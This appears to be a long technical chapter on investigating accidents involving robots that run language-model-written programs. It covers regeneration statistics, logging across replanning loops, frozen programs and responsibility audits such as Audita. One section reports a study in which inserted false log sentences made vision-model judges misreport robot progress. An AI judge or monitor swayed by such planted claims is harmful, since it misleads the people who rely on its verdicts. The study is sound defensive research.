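The saved program is evidence of what the software commanded on one occasion, and it is just as good as evidence if the model never writes the same program again. A manufacturer's lawyer might argue that the log is unreliable if the model writes something different every time, but this confuses the model's consistency with the log's reliability.

Nondeterminism normally affects regeneration but not replay. The same distinction appears in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), a study based on 320 requests to two dated GPT models. Its authors warn readers that nobody can reproduce the generation step exactly. The analysis of the saved results is different, because it involves no language model and gives the same output every time. (Exact re-execution is also part of Audita, a method covered in the section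 on dividing responsibility among people and machines.)

Replay can still go wrong if the program called the model while it ran, as some Code as Policies programs do. Unless the log contains the model's reply, the replay has to call the model again and may get a different reply. The robot should save each reply the same way as a position from the vision system.

A nondeterministic model doesn't have to make the robot unpredictable. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation in the process that uses that output. For example, an owner can settle on one program before use and run it unchanged every day (see the section on robots that rewrite their programs during the task).

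Nondeterminism limits any claim about whether the fault was typical of the model or rare. The saved program is a single example, and the investigator is looking at it only because something went wrong. It shows that the model can write such a program, but not how often it does.

### How many regenerations are enough

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the programs a model writes for a certain prompt is hazardous. The chance that one regeneration is harmless is 0.99, and the chance that *n* independent regenerations are all harmless is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hazardous program, the investigator needs

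`0.99^n ≤ 0.05`, so `n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1`

which means 299 regenerations. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, along with the chance that a test of only 20 programs finds nothing.

| Share of programs that are hazardous | Regenerations for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that 20 regenerations show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 12% |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 82% |
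| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 98% |

A small sample can easily miss an answer that the model sometimes gives. In the Feynman test, if the true rate of "New York City" is 8 in 1,000 answers, a person who ran the prompt 20 times would have about an 85% chance of never seeing it.

If an investigator regenerates a program 300 times and finds no hazard, the true hazard rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would produce 300 harmless programs in a row about one time in twenty. The rule of three approximates the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate as 3/*n* after *n* runs with no hazard.

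If a robot gets a new program for every request and handles 200 requests a day, all like the tested one, a 1% rate would mean about two hazardous programs daily. Most of them might hurt nobody, since a program that never checks for hands is harmful only when a hand is in the way.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. At temperature 0 on a quiet server, 300 runs may be nearly identical and contain little more information than a single run. The investigator should use the original settings and, with a hosted model, spread the runs over busy and quiet periods.

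Someone also has to decide what counts as hazardous, preferably before seeing the results. For the packing bench, the test might be whether the program lowers the arm faster than 0.25 metres per second without first checking for a person. An engineer could run every regenerated program on the recorded positions in a simulator and count the hazardous ones automatically. The count can depend heavily on the test. Mahmud and colleagues checked 4,962 programs in two ways. Running them with fault detectors flagged 657 and a mathematical checking tool flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were flagged by both.

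### When a maker "could not reproduce" the fault

After an accident, a robot's maker may report that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. This statement is worth very little unless it includes the number of attempts. Three harmless programs are compatible with a hazard in as many as 63% of the model's programs, and ten are compatible with a hazard in as many as 26%.

The meaning of "could not reproduce" also depends on what the engineers ran. Engineers who typed in a similar request, used the current model or lowered the sampling temperature were testing a different system. If they replayed the saved program and the arm stopped safely, that is evidence about the robot's hardware or the recorded positions, not about the model. And if the provider has withdrawn the model, "could not reproduce" may mean only that nobody could try.

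A maker could produce much better evidence by generating 3,000 programs from the full original prompt with the same model and settings. If all of them were harmless, that would put the rate of hazardous programs below about 1 in 1,000. This would be a good reason to call the fault rare with that prompt, but the saved program would still be evidence that the fault happened. The robot also might still not be safe enough to sell. If 1,000 such robots each received 50 programs a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about five hazardous programs a day.

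## Robots that rewrite their programs during the task

Testing a model by repeating its prompt is straightforward when one request produces one program. In a replanning loop, the prompt for the third program includes the results of the first two, so an engineer needs those results as well. The robot system CaP-X (March 2026) lets the model write new programs throughout the task. ACE-CaP-0 (November 2026) instead has the model finish writing before the task, then runs the same program every time without the model.

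### How CaP-X writes its next program

Fu and colleagues divide a CaP-X task into turns. In each turn, the robot runs one program to the end. The model then reads the printed output and errors, and either writes another program or stops. Nobody resets the scene between turns, so if the first program knocks a cube over, the second starts with the cube already fallen.

The programs run in a "stateful" executor modelled on an interactive Python session, so a variable that one program creates is still available to the next. One published program for lifting a red cube seems to depend on this. It first searches a camera image called `rgb`, but it doesn't load one until later, when it retries the grasp. It also calls a function, `rot_to_quat`, that it never defines and that isn't in the platform's published list of functions. The program can't run on its own as printed, though Fu and colleagues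 may have shortened it for publication.

The model gets the value of a variable only if a program prints it. In a task with stacked cubes, one program printed two positions for the red cube. The vision system had placed the cube about 70 centimetres from the robot's base, but the suggested grasp was only about 10 centimetres from the base. The model compared the two and wrote a new program that rejected any grasp within 20 centimetres of the base. The model also copied both positions into a comment, where an investigator could still read them. If the first program had printed nothing, the model would have had no numbers to compare, and the bad value might have been lost when the next program ran.

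Fu and colleagues also tried giving the code-writing model a camera image after each turn, but this lowered success compared with printed text alone. They had better results when a separate vision model compared images and described to the code-writing model what had changed since the last turn and whether the task looked finished. If the description leaves out a hand on the table, the next program may ignore the hand, and an investigator would need both the description and the images to find out why.

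### Shared functions and several models

CaP-X also has a skill library of nine functions. To build it, Fu and colleagues extracted functions from successful programs by 12 models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the ones that kept recurring. A robot may therefore run code originally written by a model its owner has never used.

One of the nine, `select_top_down_grasp`, rejects grasps that are too far from vertical. Its default threshold is 0.8, which allows a tilt of up to about 37 degrees. If an update lowered the default to 0.5, the same call would accept a tilt of up to 60 degrees. Fu and colleagues built the library only once, but they expect such libraries to grow as robots complete more tasks.

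The full system gets three programs each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A further model call, instructed to assume that none of the nine is fully correct, combines them into one. After the first turn, the nine responses also include votes on whether to continue. If the final program has no check for a person, an investigator needs all nine candidates to tell whether they all lacked the check or the combining step removed it.

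### An agent that acts between programs

Jia, Lin and colleagues gave a model even more control during the task in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (September 2026). The model decides when to take a picture, writes and runs scripts, sends movement commands and checks the results. In one assembly task, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The model changed its grip by 15 degrees, lowered the tube upright and continued. The run took 48.6 minutes, about two thirds of it spent on planning and reasoning.

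The scripts from such a run don't always contain the robot's commands. In another run, a script called `fit_head.py` calculated a horizontal target of (0.51325, −0.15820) metres. The model then sent a separate movement command with the target (0.5133, −0.1582). Jia and colleagues could connect the two because they had both records. An investigator with only the script could not tell whether the model had changed the target before sending it.

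The model can also save notes for later runs, including grasp settings that worked, corrections and reusable programs. In a block pyramid task, runs were on average 17.8% shorter with the fifth version of these notes than with none. Jia and colleagues gave notes written by GPT-6 Astra to a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which then succeeded more often. A bad grip setting found after an accident could therefore have come from a note that a different model wrote a week earlier.

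### Five programs and one injury

The following accident is invented. A robot arm on a laboratory bench is packing glass jars into a crate, using a session in which variables persist. The first program measures the bench and sets a height for carrying the jars:

```python
crate = find("crate")
travel_z = max_height("bench") + 0.15
print("Bench scanned")
```

The tallest object is 0.18 metres high, so `travel_z` is 0.33. Each jar hangs 10 centimetres below the gripper, which leaves 5 centimetres of clearance. The second program packs a jar without trouble. A technician then puts a steel stand, 0.30 metres tall, between the remaining jars and the crate. The third program runs:

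```python
jar = find("second jar")
grasp(jar)
move_to(jar.x, jar.y, travel_z)
move_to(crate.x, crate.y, travel_z)
release()
print("Jar 2 in crate")
```

The bottom of the jar is now at 0.23 metres. It hits the stand and shatters, and the glass cuts the technician's hand. The arm carries the neck of the jar to the crate, and the program prints "Jar 2 in crate".

| Program | Running | What happens | `travel_z` |
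|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:01 to 10:02:04 | Measures the bench | 0.33 |
| 2 | 10:02:21 to 10:02:39 | Packs the first jar | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10:02:56 to 10:03:14 | The second jar hits the stand at 10:03:06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 10:03:31 to 10:03:34 | Measures the bench again, now with the stand | 0.45 |
| 5 | 10:03:51 to 10:04:02 | Is carrying the third jar when a colleague presses the stop button | 0.45 |

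The pauses of about 17 seconds are realistic. Fu and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's average time to write a program ranged from 7 to 24 seconds across different versions of CaP-X.

Suppose the laboratory saved only program 5. It is the same as program 3 except for the jar, and it gives the carrying height only as the variable `travel_z`. An engineer who looks up the variable in the session would find 0.45, and at that height the robot would carry a jar 5 centimetres above the stand. A replay with that value would show no collision, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the technician had knocked the jar over.

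Saving program 3 as well would help, but it contains no number either. Program 1 contains the formula but not the measured height, and it printed only "Bench scanned". If it had printed `travel_z`, the output would contain the value that caused the accident. Because it didn't, the engineer has to work out the height from the joint readings or the first camera image.

Program 1 measured the bench correctly, and program 3 would have been safe a minute earlier. The mistake was that program 3 reused the measurement after the bench had changed. A faster version of Jia and colleagues' system has a partial safeguard that discards measurements a contact may have made unreliable. It would not have helped here, because the stand was added without touching the robot. A rule that measurements expire after 20 seconds would have made program 3 measure again.

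### Which program was in force

The colleague pressed the stop button during program 5, so an investigator who used the time of the stop would blame the wrong program. If a wall camera's clock was 30 seconds fast, its footage would place the collision at 10:03:36, when no program was running. The investigator could then start looking for somebody who had moved the arm by hand.

Start and stop times on the robot's own clock are mostly enough to match a movement to its program in CaP-X, where each program finishes before the model writes the next. They are not enough for Agent as Policy, because its robot controller works independently of the model, which can keep reasoning while an arm moves. Each arm carries out its commands in order, but two arms can move at once. The movement that injured someone may therefore not have come from the newest script. Every movement command needs a label identifying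 the script or model response it came from, along with the times when the movement began and ended.

### What to save at every turn

For the jar accident, an investigator would need five records from each turn.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The complete program | That program 3 used `travel_z` without measuring the bench again |
| The session state before and after the program | That `travel_z` was 0.33 during the collision and 0.45 afterwards |
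| The images shown to the model | Whether the stand was visible when the model wrote program 3 |
| Start and stop times | That program 3 was running at 10:03:06 |
| The library version | What `grasp` and the other shared functions did that day |

The session state has to include functions as well as numbers. If program 1 defines its own version of `grasp`, program 3 uses that version, so investigators can't rely on the official library to learn what `grasp` did. Each snapshot can leave out large items such as camera images if it identifies the stored files.

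A complete archive of camera images doesn't show which ones the model had at a given point. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested robot agents in *CodeActionBench* using software that includes images from only the two most recent rounds of observation in each request. When a conversation gets close to the model's length limit, the software keeps the eight latest messages and tool results word for word and condenses older exchanges into short records. The model can retrieve earlier images. An investigator who assumes the model had every image in the archive could blame it for ignoring an image it no longer had.

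In CaP-X, a person can type feedback between turns, such as "grasped the apple too high", and the model changes its next program in response. The log should also include this feedback, the printed output and the image-comparison module's descriptions, all exactly as the model received them.

### One sentence can change a verdict

Printed messages are the easiest part of such a log to read, but they can be wrong, as "Jar 2 in crate" was. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested whether messages like this affect vision models that judge a robot's work. They used 240 short clips, half of which human annotators had labelled as progress and half as regress. Each model received up to 12 frames and had to choose between the two labels.

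The researchers then added a sentence to clips in which the robot was moving further from completing its task, saying that the robot was advancing the task and the current step was going as planned. For comparison, they used a neutral sentence about how the camera had recorded the frames. They counted only clips that a model had judged correctly when played both forwards and in reverse, because a model could otherwise get the right answer from clues such as the clip's length.

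| Model | Clips counted | Changed to "progress" by the false sentence | Changed by the neutral sentence | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 35.2 |

When Zhao and Yang repeated the original question, five or six of each model's verdicts changed by chance. Gemini's result is also weaker than it looks, because its difference fell to 1.8 points on the 56 clips that all three models had judged correctly in both directions. For the other two models, the effect is much too large to dismiss as chance.

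Claims that the task was complete affected Qwen even more. Zhao and Yang had another model write eight such claims for each task and used the first that changed Qwen's verdict. When they asked again with the same claim, Qwen judged the task complete in 37 of 73 clips, compared with 7 when they selected unrelated log lines in the same way. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini.

A warning that the log might be inaccurate cut GPT-6.1 Sol's changed verdicts from 32 to 1, but it also made Gemini and Qwen benefit less from accurate logs. In CaP-X, Fu and colleagues tried a longer warning that told the code-writing model not to trust printed output blindly and to look for evidence that each step had worked. Average success over seven tasks was 65.4% with this prompt and 68.3% without it, so a warning may not improve task success even if it improves individual judgements.

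Software can also print a false message without an attacker. Zhao and Yang point out that it may infer success from the controller's status after an object has slipped out of the gripper. If a vision model reads that message alongside the images, it may wrongly confirm success, and the next program will start from a false account of the scene. CaP-X partly avoids this because its image-comparison module receives the task and the images but not the printed output, though its code-writing model still reads that output.

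An investigator who uses a vision model to search hours of footage should first give it the footage without the log. People might also do well to watch the video before reading the log, though the experiment tested only models, with invented messages and single clips. Lyu and colleagues record an agent's claim to have finished and use separate software to check the result. An accident log could do the same by labelling "Jar 2 in crate" as the program's message and storing the jar's measured position next to it.

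### Freezing the program first

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026), by the ACE-CaP Team, limits all rewriting to a development stage. During that stage, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, tested and revised programs for a two-armed robot. It could test ideas in simulation or ask a person to demonstrate a task by guiding the robot's arms. People could reset the scene up to ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. The team then froze each program and ran it 30 times on the real robot.

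| Task | Successes in 30 trials | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a charger into a socket | 30 | 1.65 |
| Put chicken pieces on a plate | 29 | 1.12 |
| Nest cups | 28 | 1.58 |
| Turn a parcel the right way round | 28 | 0.97 |
| Remove a bottle cap | 27 | 2.23 |
| Put flowers in a vase | 27 | 1.37 |
| Pack a pair of shoes | 27 | 2.27 |
| Pack bread | 25 | 1.93 |

That makes 221 successes in 240 trials, or 92.1%. But each task had few trials, and even thirty successes in a row, as with the charger, are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

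After an accident with a frozen program, the investigator would have a single file to examine and could compare the accident with earlier runs of the same code. If the arm had inserted 500 chargers safely, the investigator could look for what was different about the 501st. The perception values would still matter, because the program reads the cameras on every run.

### The plug that the robot never picked up

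The team also tried other ways of developing the charger program. In one, the model received demonstrations, built a simulation and refined its program there over ten rounds, with four simulated robots running at once. The program ran on the real robot only after this refinement, and it failed all 30 trials. The robot couldn't grasp the plug, so it never got as far as the socket.

The team attributes this to differences between the simulated and real cameras. The simulated images were cleaner, and the simulated depth readings didn't include the real sensor's blind zone at close range. The model had refined its code for information that the real robot didn't always have. This explanation is plausible, but the team says only that the failure is "consistent with an observation mismatch", and the result comes from a single development run. An engineer could test the explanation by replaying the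 frozen program on a recorded depth image with the missing areas filled in, and checking whether the program then chose a workable grasp.

The successful charger program came from a model that could use simulation at any time but also tested its work on the real robot, so simulation itself was not the problem. A program produced by the same process without simulation succeeded in 26 of 30 trials.

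An investigator should be wary if a manufacturer reports that a program works in simulation, because the simulator may not reproduce the fault in the camera data that caused the accident.

### Traceability against recovery

A frozen program can retry a failed grasp if its code includes a retry, but it can't devise a new response to a situation its developers didn't anticipate. Jia and colleagues compared their agent with ASPIRE, a system that refines a program in simulation and on the real robot and then freezes it. On three building and assembly tasks, the frozen programs succeeded in 3 of 25 real trials and the agent succeeded in 23. The researchers adapted ASPIRE to their own robot, and another team might have got better results with it. They also placed the objects at random in each trial, which makes the tasks harder for a fixed program but is realistic for many workplaces.

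*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches in simulation, using the same models and ready-made tools for both. A model succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts when it inspected the scene and wrote one program in advance, and in 28 of 50 when it chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one.

ACE-CaP-0's much better results are probably due in large part to its development stage. The successful charger program took 2.6 hours to develop, with trials on the real robot, while the models in Ge and colleagues' test could only look at the scene and do some dry runs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but freezing a program looks much more promising after hours of real testing than immediately after the model has written it.

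None of these experiments measured injuries or damage. A robot that drops a block and stops has failed its task but may have hurt nobody, while a robot that recovers keeps moving. In the jar accident, the arm ran two more programs over broken glass after cutting the technician. A robot that rewrites its programs near people should stop after an unexplained collision and wait for a person, even if this lowers its success rate.

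Logging can restore much of the traceability that a loop loses. With all five records from every turn, an investigator could reconstruct the jar accident about as well as if the program had been frozen. But logging can't make up for the fact that nobody can test program 3 before the task begins, because it doesn't exist yet.

Ge and colleagues' own system is a compromise. Its developers test and freeze the tools, and the model chooses which to use and with what values, so every call would run tested code. The models averaged between 3.5 and 10 movement calls per attempt in simulated tasks, so the log would be short. The model could still supply an outdated height, as program 3 did. For a robot that repeats one job beside people, a frozen program with extensive real testing is probably the better choice. For varied work, frozen tools with a full log of every turn would preserve much of the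 ability to recover.

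## Dividing responsibility among people and machines

Even a complete log of the jar accident would not establish who should be held responsible for the technician's cut hand. The technician put the steel stand in the way, the model's program reused an old measurement, and the laboratory chose a robot that didn't look for new obstacles. If any one of these had not happened, the jar would have reached the crate.

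### The parties to a generated program

At the packing bench, where a robot arm broke a worker's finger, at least five parties could share responsibility.

| Party | What it controlled | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | How the model turns "quickly" into a speed | The model often leaves out checks for people |
| The engineers who wrote the primitives | What `set_speed` and `move_to` do | An update doubled the speed |
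| The firm that installed the robot | The cameras, the safety limits and perhaps the prompt's standing text | It left a speed limit switched off |
| Whoever gave the instruction | The words and the moment | She asked for speed with her hand near the mat |
| Whoever approved or supervised | Whether the program ran and when to stop it | He approved a program he hadn't read |

One company may fill several of these roles, and the vision system may come from yet another.

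Providers may try to limit their share of responsibility in advance. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind tells people who want to test its robot models that they are responsible for using them safely. The company designed the models to stop work when a person enters the area, but doesn't guarantee this as a safety-rated system. A firm that installed such a robot beside people with no other protection would have difficulty arguing that it hadn't been warned.

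A lawsuit over a death in a Michigan factory shows how such parties can fare in court, although the robots there ran conventional programs. In July 2015, Wanda Holbrook was working on a line that made trailer hitches. The parts maker Flex-N-Gate had bought robots from FANUC and hired Prodomax to build and install the line around them, according to a Michigan federal court's opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021). Walls divided the line into six zones. Holbrook's husband alleged that a robot from another zone entered the one where she was working and crushed her head, Courthouse News reported. He sued Flex-N-Gate, Prodomax and three robot makers.

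The judge dismissed one robot maker from the case in August 2019, ruling that none of its machines had played a part. Flex-N-Gate was dismissed in 2021 because state law blocked the negligence claim, according to Law360's case summary, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. A log of each robot's commands could probably have shown within a day whose robots were involved, which instead took two years to find out.

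Holbrook's employer was not a defendant, even though it was the only party with an official finding against it. OSHA found that it had not been using lockout, the practice of cutting a machine's power and locking it off during maintenance. The fine was $7,000, according to Food Manufacturing's *widower sues equipment manufacturers*. But FindLaw explains that employers are generally not liable for an employee's death unless it results from an intentional act. An investigator should therefore report separately on whether a party broke a safety rule, whether it caused the death, and whether it owes compensation.

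### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) worries that nobody will be to blame for what learning machines do. He argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. Makers gradually lose this control over machines that learn. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible, because the maker could not have predicted this.

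Matthias's article predates robot code written by language models, but it covers a similar case in which software evolves other software. He describes the result as a layer of machine-generated code between programmers and their product. Similarly, no person chose the speed of 0.8 at the packing bench.

The gap is probably narrower for generated programs than for the machines Matthias had in mind. He was especially concerned about neural networks, whose contents nobody can read, and he accepts that people can inspect and correct systems that store explicit rules. Somebody could have read the twelve lines of the packing-bench program. The employer also chose to run unread programs next to people's hands, and could have foreseen the general risk even if not this injury. Matthias similarly concedes that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. He distinguishes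 this from responsibility for the elevator's particular mistake, though an injured person may not care about the difference.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) raises the opposite worry, that blame will land on the nearest person. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error because operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the indirect reading was wrong.

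Elish also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe, where the police chief suggested within days that the company was probably not at fault. This example is less clear-cut because the NTSB later found that the operator had been neglecting the road. The early blame on the operator was fair but incomplete, since it left out the software that kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions and the managers who supervised the operator poorly.

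Operators don't always get the blame for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. This is a good reason to secure a robot's log quickly, before people decide that whoever was standing next to the robot was at fault.

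### How much responsibility an approval carries

The person who clicks "approve" is the most exposed to this kind of blame. An approval should count against that person only if the fault was visible and they had time to notice it and could realistically have refused.

In the near miss with Anthropic's robot dog, someone who knew where the table was could have caught the mistake with quick arithmetic if they had seen the command's speed and duration, but not if they had seen only a file name.

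Long periods without trouble make a supervisor's job harder. Elish cites aviation research showing that pilots generally become less aware as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. A supervisor who has approved 200 harmless programs is in much the same position. If the log shows that a supervisor approved a 90-line program after 0.8 seconds, the supervisor plainly didn't read it. The investigator should then find out whether the employer's schedule left enough time to read it.

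### How Audita grades responsibility

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) try to replace arguments about responsibility with a calculation. Their method covers every participant that can send or withhold a command, including language models, robot controllers and human supervisors.

Each participant sends its messages over a shared, recorded channel. A message includes its author, the command, its intended effect, and a signature. Unusually, it also cites the earlier messages it acts on, and by citing them the author admits to having acted because of them. The channel rejects any command without a citation, and recipients sign for what they receive, so a deleted message leaves a gap that others can see. Hash chains protect the stored record.

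After an accident, the investigator defines the harm as a condition that software can check, such as a person coming within half a metre of a moving robot. Audita then follows the citations back from the movement that caused the harm and collects every message along the way.

Audita then checks whether each command affected the outcome. Suppose a planner tells an arm to take a dangerous route, a stop command arrives before the arm moves, and a different command later causes an injury. The planner may have broken a rule, but its command didn't cause the injury, so Audita removes that command from the list of causes.

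The remaining messages go through a counterfactual test. Audita runs the incident again with some of them changed, usually by leaving them out, to see whether the harm still happens. Each successful change gets a grade:

`ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)`

Here `X` is a set of messages, none of them unnecessary, that would have prevented the harm if changed, and `|X|` is the number of messages in it. `W` is a set of other messages that the test has to hold fixed as they were on the day. A participant's grade is the highest value given by any `X` that includes one of its messages. In all of Du and Chen's own incidents, `W` is unnecessary and the grade is `1/|X|`.

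The idea comes from *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), which compares two elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result by switching sides, so each supporter gets a responsibility grade of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, six supporters would have had to switch, so each gets one sixth. The grades add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the landslide, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

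The four parts of Audita's report come from the law of negligence. Duty covers the rules that applied to each participant, and breach covers the rules it broke. Causation is the grade for how much each participant contributed to the outcome, and harm is the damage that resulted. A participant is culpable only if it broke a duty and was a cause of the harm.

### Two commands that would each have caused the injury

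Suppose two programs can each request that a robot arm move faster. One is a planner built on a language model, and the other is a scheduler set to meet a delivery deadline. A dispatcher raises the arm's speed if either program requests it. Both do, the dispatcher sends one command that cites both requests, and the arm, now moving faster, breaks a worker's finger.

Either the planner's request or the scheduler's would have had the same result alone, so a method that removes one request at a time would clear them both, which is absurd. If Audita removes both requests, the arm stays slow and the worker has time to pull her hand away. `X` contains two messages and `W` is empty, so the planner and the scheduler each get a grade of 1/2.

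The dispatcher gets a 1, because removing its one command would have prevented the injury. Audita marks it as a "conduit", meaning it faithfully passed on what others had asked for. Judged by the numbers alone, the dispatcher would seem twice as responsible as the planner, but most people would conclude nearly the reverse. A jury's percentages, by contrast, are shares of a whole, like the 33% that the jury assigned to Tesla in Benavides v. Tesla.

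If the dispatcher's command had cited only the planner's request, the planner would get a 1 and the scheduler a 0. The result can therefore depend on what each message's author cites. When the author is a language model, its citations are generated text, like the comments in its programs. If the model acted on a message but didn't cite it, the omission could wrongly clear the sender.

This example is useful mainly for checking the arithmetic. Du and Chen took the pattern of two causes, each enough to produce the accident alone, from legal theory. None of the 42 public records of robot accidents they collected to guide their tests contained that pattern.

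### A stop command that nobody sent

Missing safeguards are much more common. In eleven of the 42 records, a safeguard was missing; for example, nobody had locked off the power. In seven more, a machine started unexpectedly during maintenance.

Suppose a camera reports that a technician has entered a robot's area. The supervising program must send a stop within half a second, but it sends nothing, and the arm hits her two seconds later. Every message in the log may be correct, so Audita treats the missing stop as an event. It works out which stop the supervising program's rules required, inserts it, and reruns the incident. The arm halts in time, so `X` contains only the missing stop and the supervising program gets a grade of 1.

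| Finding | Supervising program | Program that moved the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Send a stop within half a second | Keep to the permitted route and speed |
| Breach | Yes | No |
| Causation | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | The technician's injury | The technician's injury |
| Result | Culpable | Involved but not culpable |

The program that moved the arm also gets a 1, because the technician would have been safe if the arm had stayed still, so the two differ only in the breach finding.

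### Mathematics problems and simulated robots

Du and Chen tested Audita on live language models and simulated robots, but not on real robots. In the live tests, a planner, three solvers, a program that combined their answers and a checker worked on school mathematics problems. Du and Chen introduced faults and compared several methods of assigning responsibility. They measured each method's error as the total difference between the grades it gave and the correct grades.

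| Method | Error on mathematics problems | Error on simulated robot incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values, which average each participant's effect over many combinations | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.159 to 0.170 | 0.000 |

The lower of Audita's two mathematics scores comes from a version that was never given the correct answers to the problems. This matters in practice because a factory has no such answers to provide.

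The comparison with the judge favored Audita. The judge could name only one culprit, but in 138 of the 145 live cases that went wrong, a solver and the combining program were jointly responsible. The correct grades also come from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. Shapley values came much closer to Audita than the judge did, and with the smallest model they beat it, at 0.041 against Audita's 0.111.

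The robot incidents come from CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 simulated accidents that Du and Chen built for this purpose. Audita's score of zero means its software calculates the grades correctly, which they checked with separately written code. The score doesn't show that a court would agree with the grades, or that the method would work with a real robot's noisy sensors.

In 300 simulated accidents that no participant had caused, Audita blamed nobody, but the language-model judge named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This result should worry investigators most. A newer model might do better, but investigators who want a chatbot to assign fault from a log should first test it on accidents that were nobody's fault.

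Audita also lost its advantage when it couldn't rerun an incident. On an outside collection of 184 fixed logs, it identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for three kinds of language-model judge. It found the decisive step in 32.1% of cases, and the judges in 25.5% to 33.7%. Better prompts may help the judges. ResearAI reports 47.46% accuracy at finding the step with *A2P*, which leads a language model through a three-step causal analysis, though possibly on different logs.

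### When nobody can run the incident again exactly

Audita's results are exact only if somebody can repeat the incident exactly, with the same model weights, software and random choices. Du and Chen even require the server to process one replay at a time and do no other work, because batching causes rounding differences.

With a hosted model, the investigator has to replay the incident many times with and without the suspected cause, then compare how often the harm occurs. To limit the chance of a false accusation to `α`, Du and Chen require the observed drop in risk to exceed a chosen minimum by `2ε`, where

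`ε = √(ln(4/α) / (2n))`

and `n` is the number of replays of each version. With `α` at 5%, the extra margin is 66 percentage points for 20 replays, 30 points for 100, and about 9 for 1,000. Twenty replays of each are therefore enough if removing a command cuts the injury rate from 100% to zero. If it only halves a rate of 40%, even 100 are too few.

The investigator also reports how closely the replayed movements match the recorded ones. A poor match may mean that the provider has changed the model since the accident.

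To find out whether the speed mattered at the packing bench, an engineer can change the speed on line 4 from 0.8 to 0.25 and rerun the saved program on the recorded positions. But the replay can't reproduce the worker's movements, so the engineer has to assume when the worker would have pulled her hand away.

Even with perfect replay, incidents with many possible causes are slow to analyze, because each additional command that might be a cause roughly doubles the computing time. Analyzing eight such commands took 0.92 seconds, and analyzing fourteen took 62 seconds. At that rate, thirty would take about 47 days. An investigator examining a long replanning loop would need to narrow the list of commands first.

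### Perception outside the record

Audita can clear a participant completely only if all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel. A robot's vision system can easily break this condition. Suppose a wrong position for the mat reached the packing bench program as the return value of an ordinary function call. The audit would contain the instruction, the program and the arm's movement, but nothing from the vision system, so the vision system's maker could not receive a grade, while the program would get a 1.

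Du and Chen tested a version of this by moving 31% of the coordination between simulated participants off the record. The audit then missed 15.7% of the responsibility, but in 1,200 runs it never assigned anyone too much. This suggests that such gaps are unlikely to make an audit blame innocent people, but they could make it harder for an injured person to establish who was at fault. The test covered only hidden coordination between participants, and a bad camera reading may affect the audit differently.

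Putting every returned position into a signed message would help but would not be enough, because Audita normally tests a message by removing it. Without any position for the mat, the program would probably stop with an error and the worker's finger would not be injured. The vision system would therefore get a 1 whether the position it returned was right or wrong. To distinguish these cases, an engineer would have to replace the recorded position with the measured one, as in an ordinary replay.

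The breach finding might not help either, because Audita judges participants only by their own messages and the information they had. A vision system that processed its image as specified but mistook a sleeve for a mat would have broken no duty. Du and Chen call this an honest error and prove that no audit based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

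Everybody at the packing bench could therefore be judged involved but not culpable, which is the responsibility gap again. The worker might still be entitled to compensation, since some liability laws don't require fault (see the section on European law).

### Whose signature it is

Audita also assumes that nobody steals a signing key. On a real robot, the keys for the planner, the vision system and the controller might all be on one computer that the installer maintains, and anyone who controlled that computer could sign as any of them. With a hosted model, the provider would have to sign each reply on its own servers, because a signature added by the robot's computer would prove only that the computer had recorded the reply.

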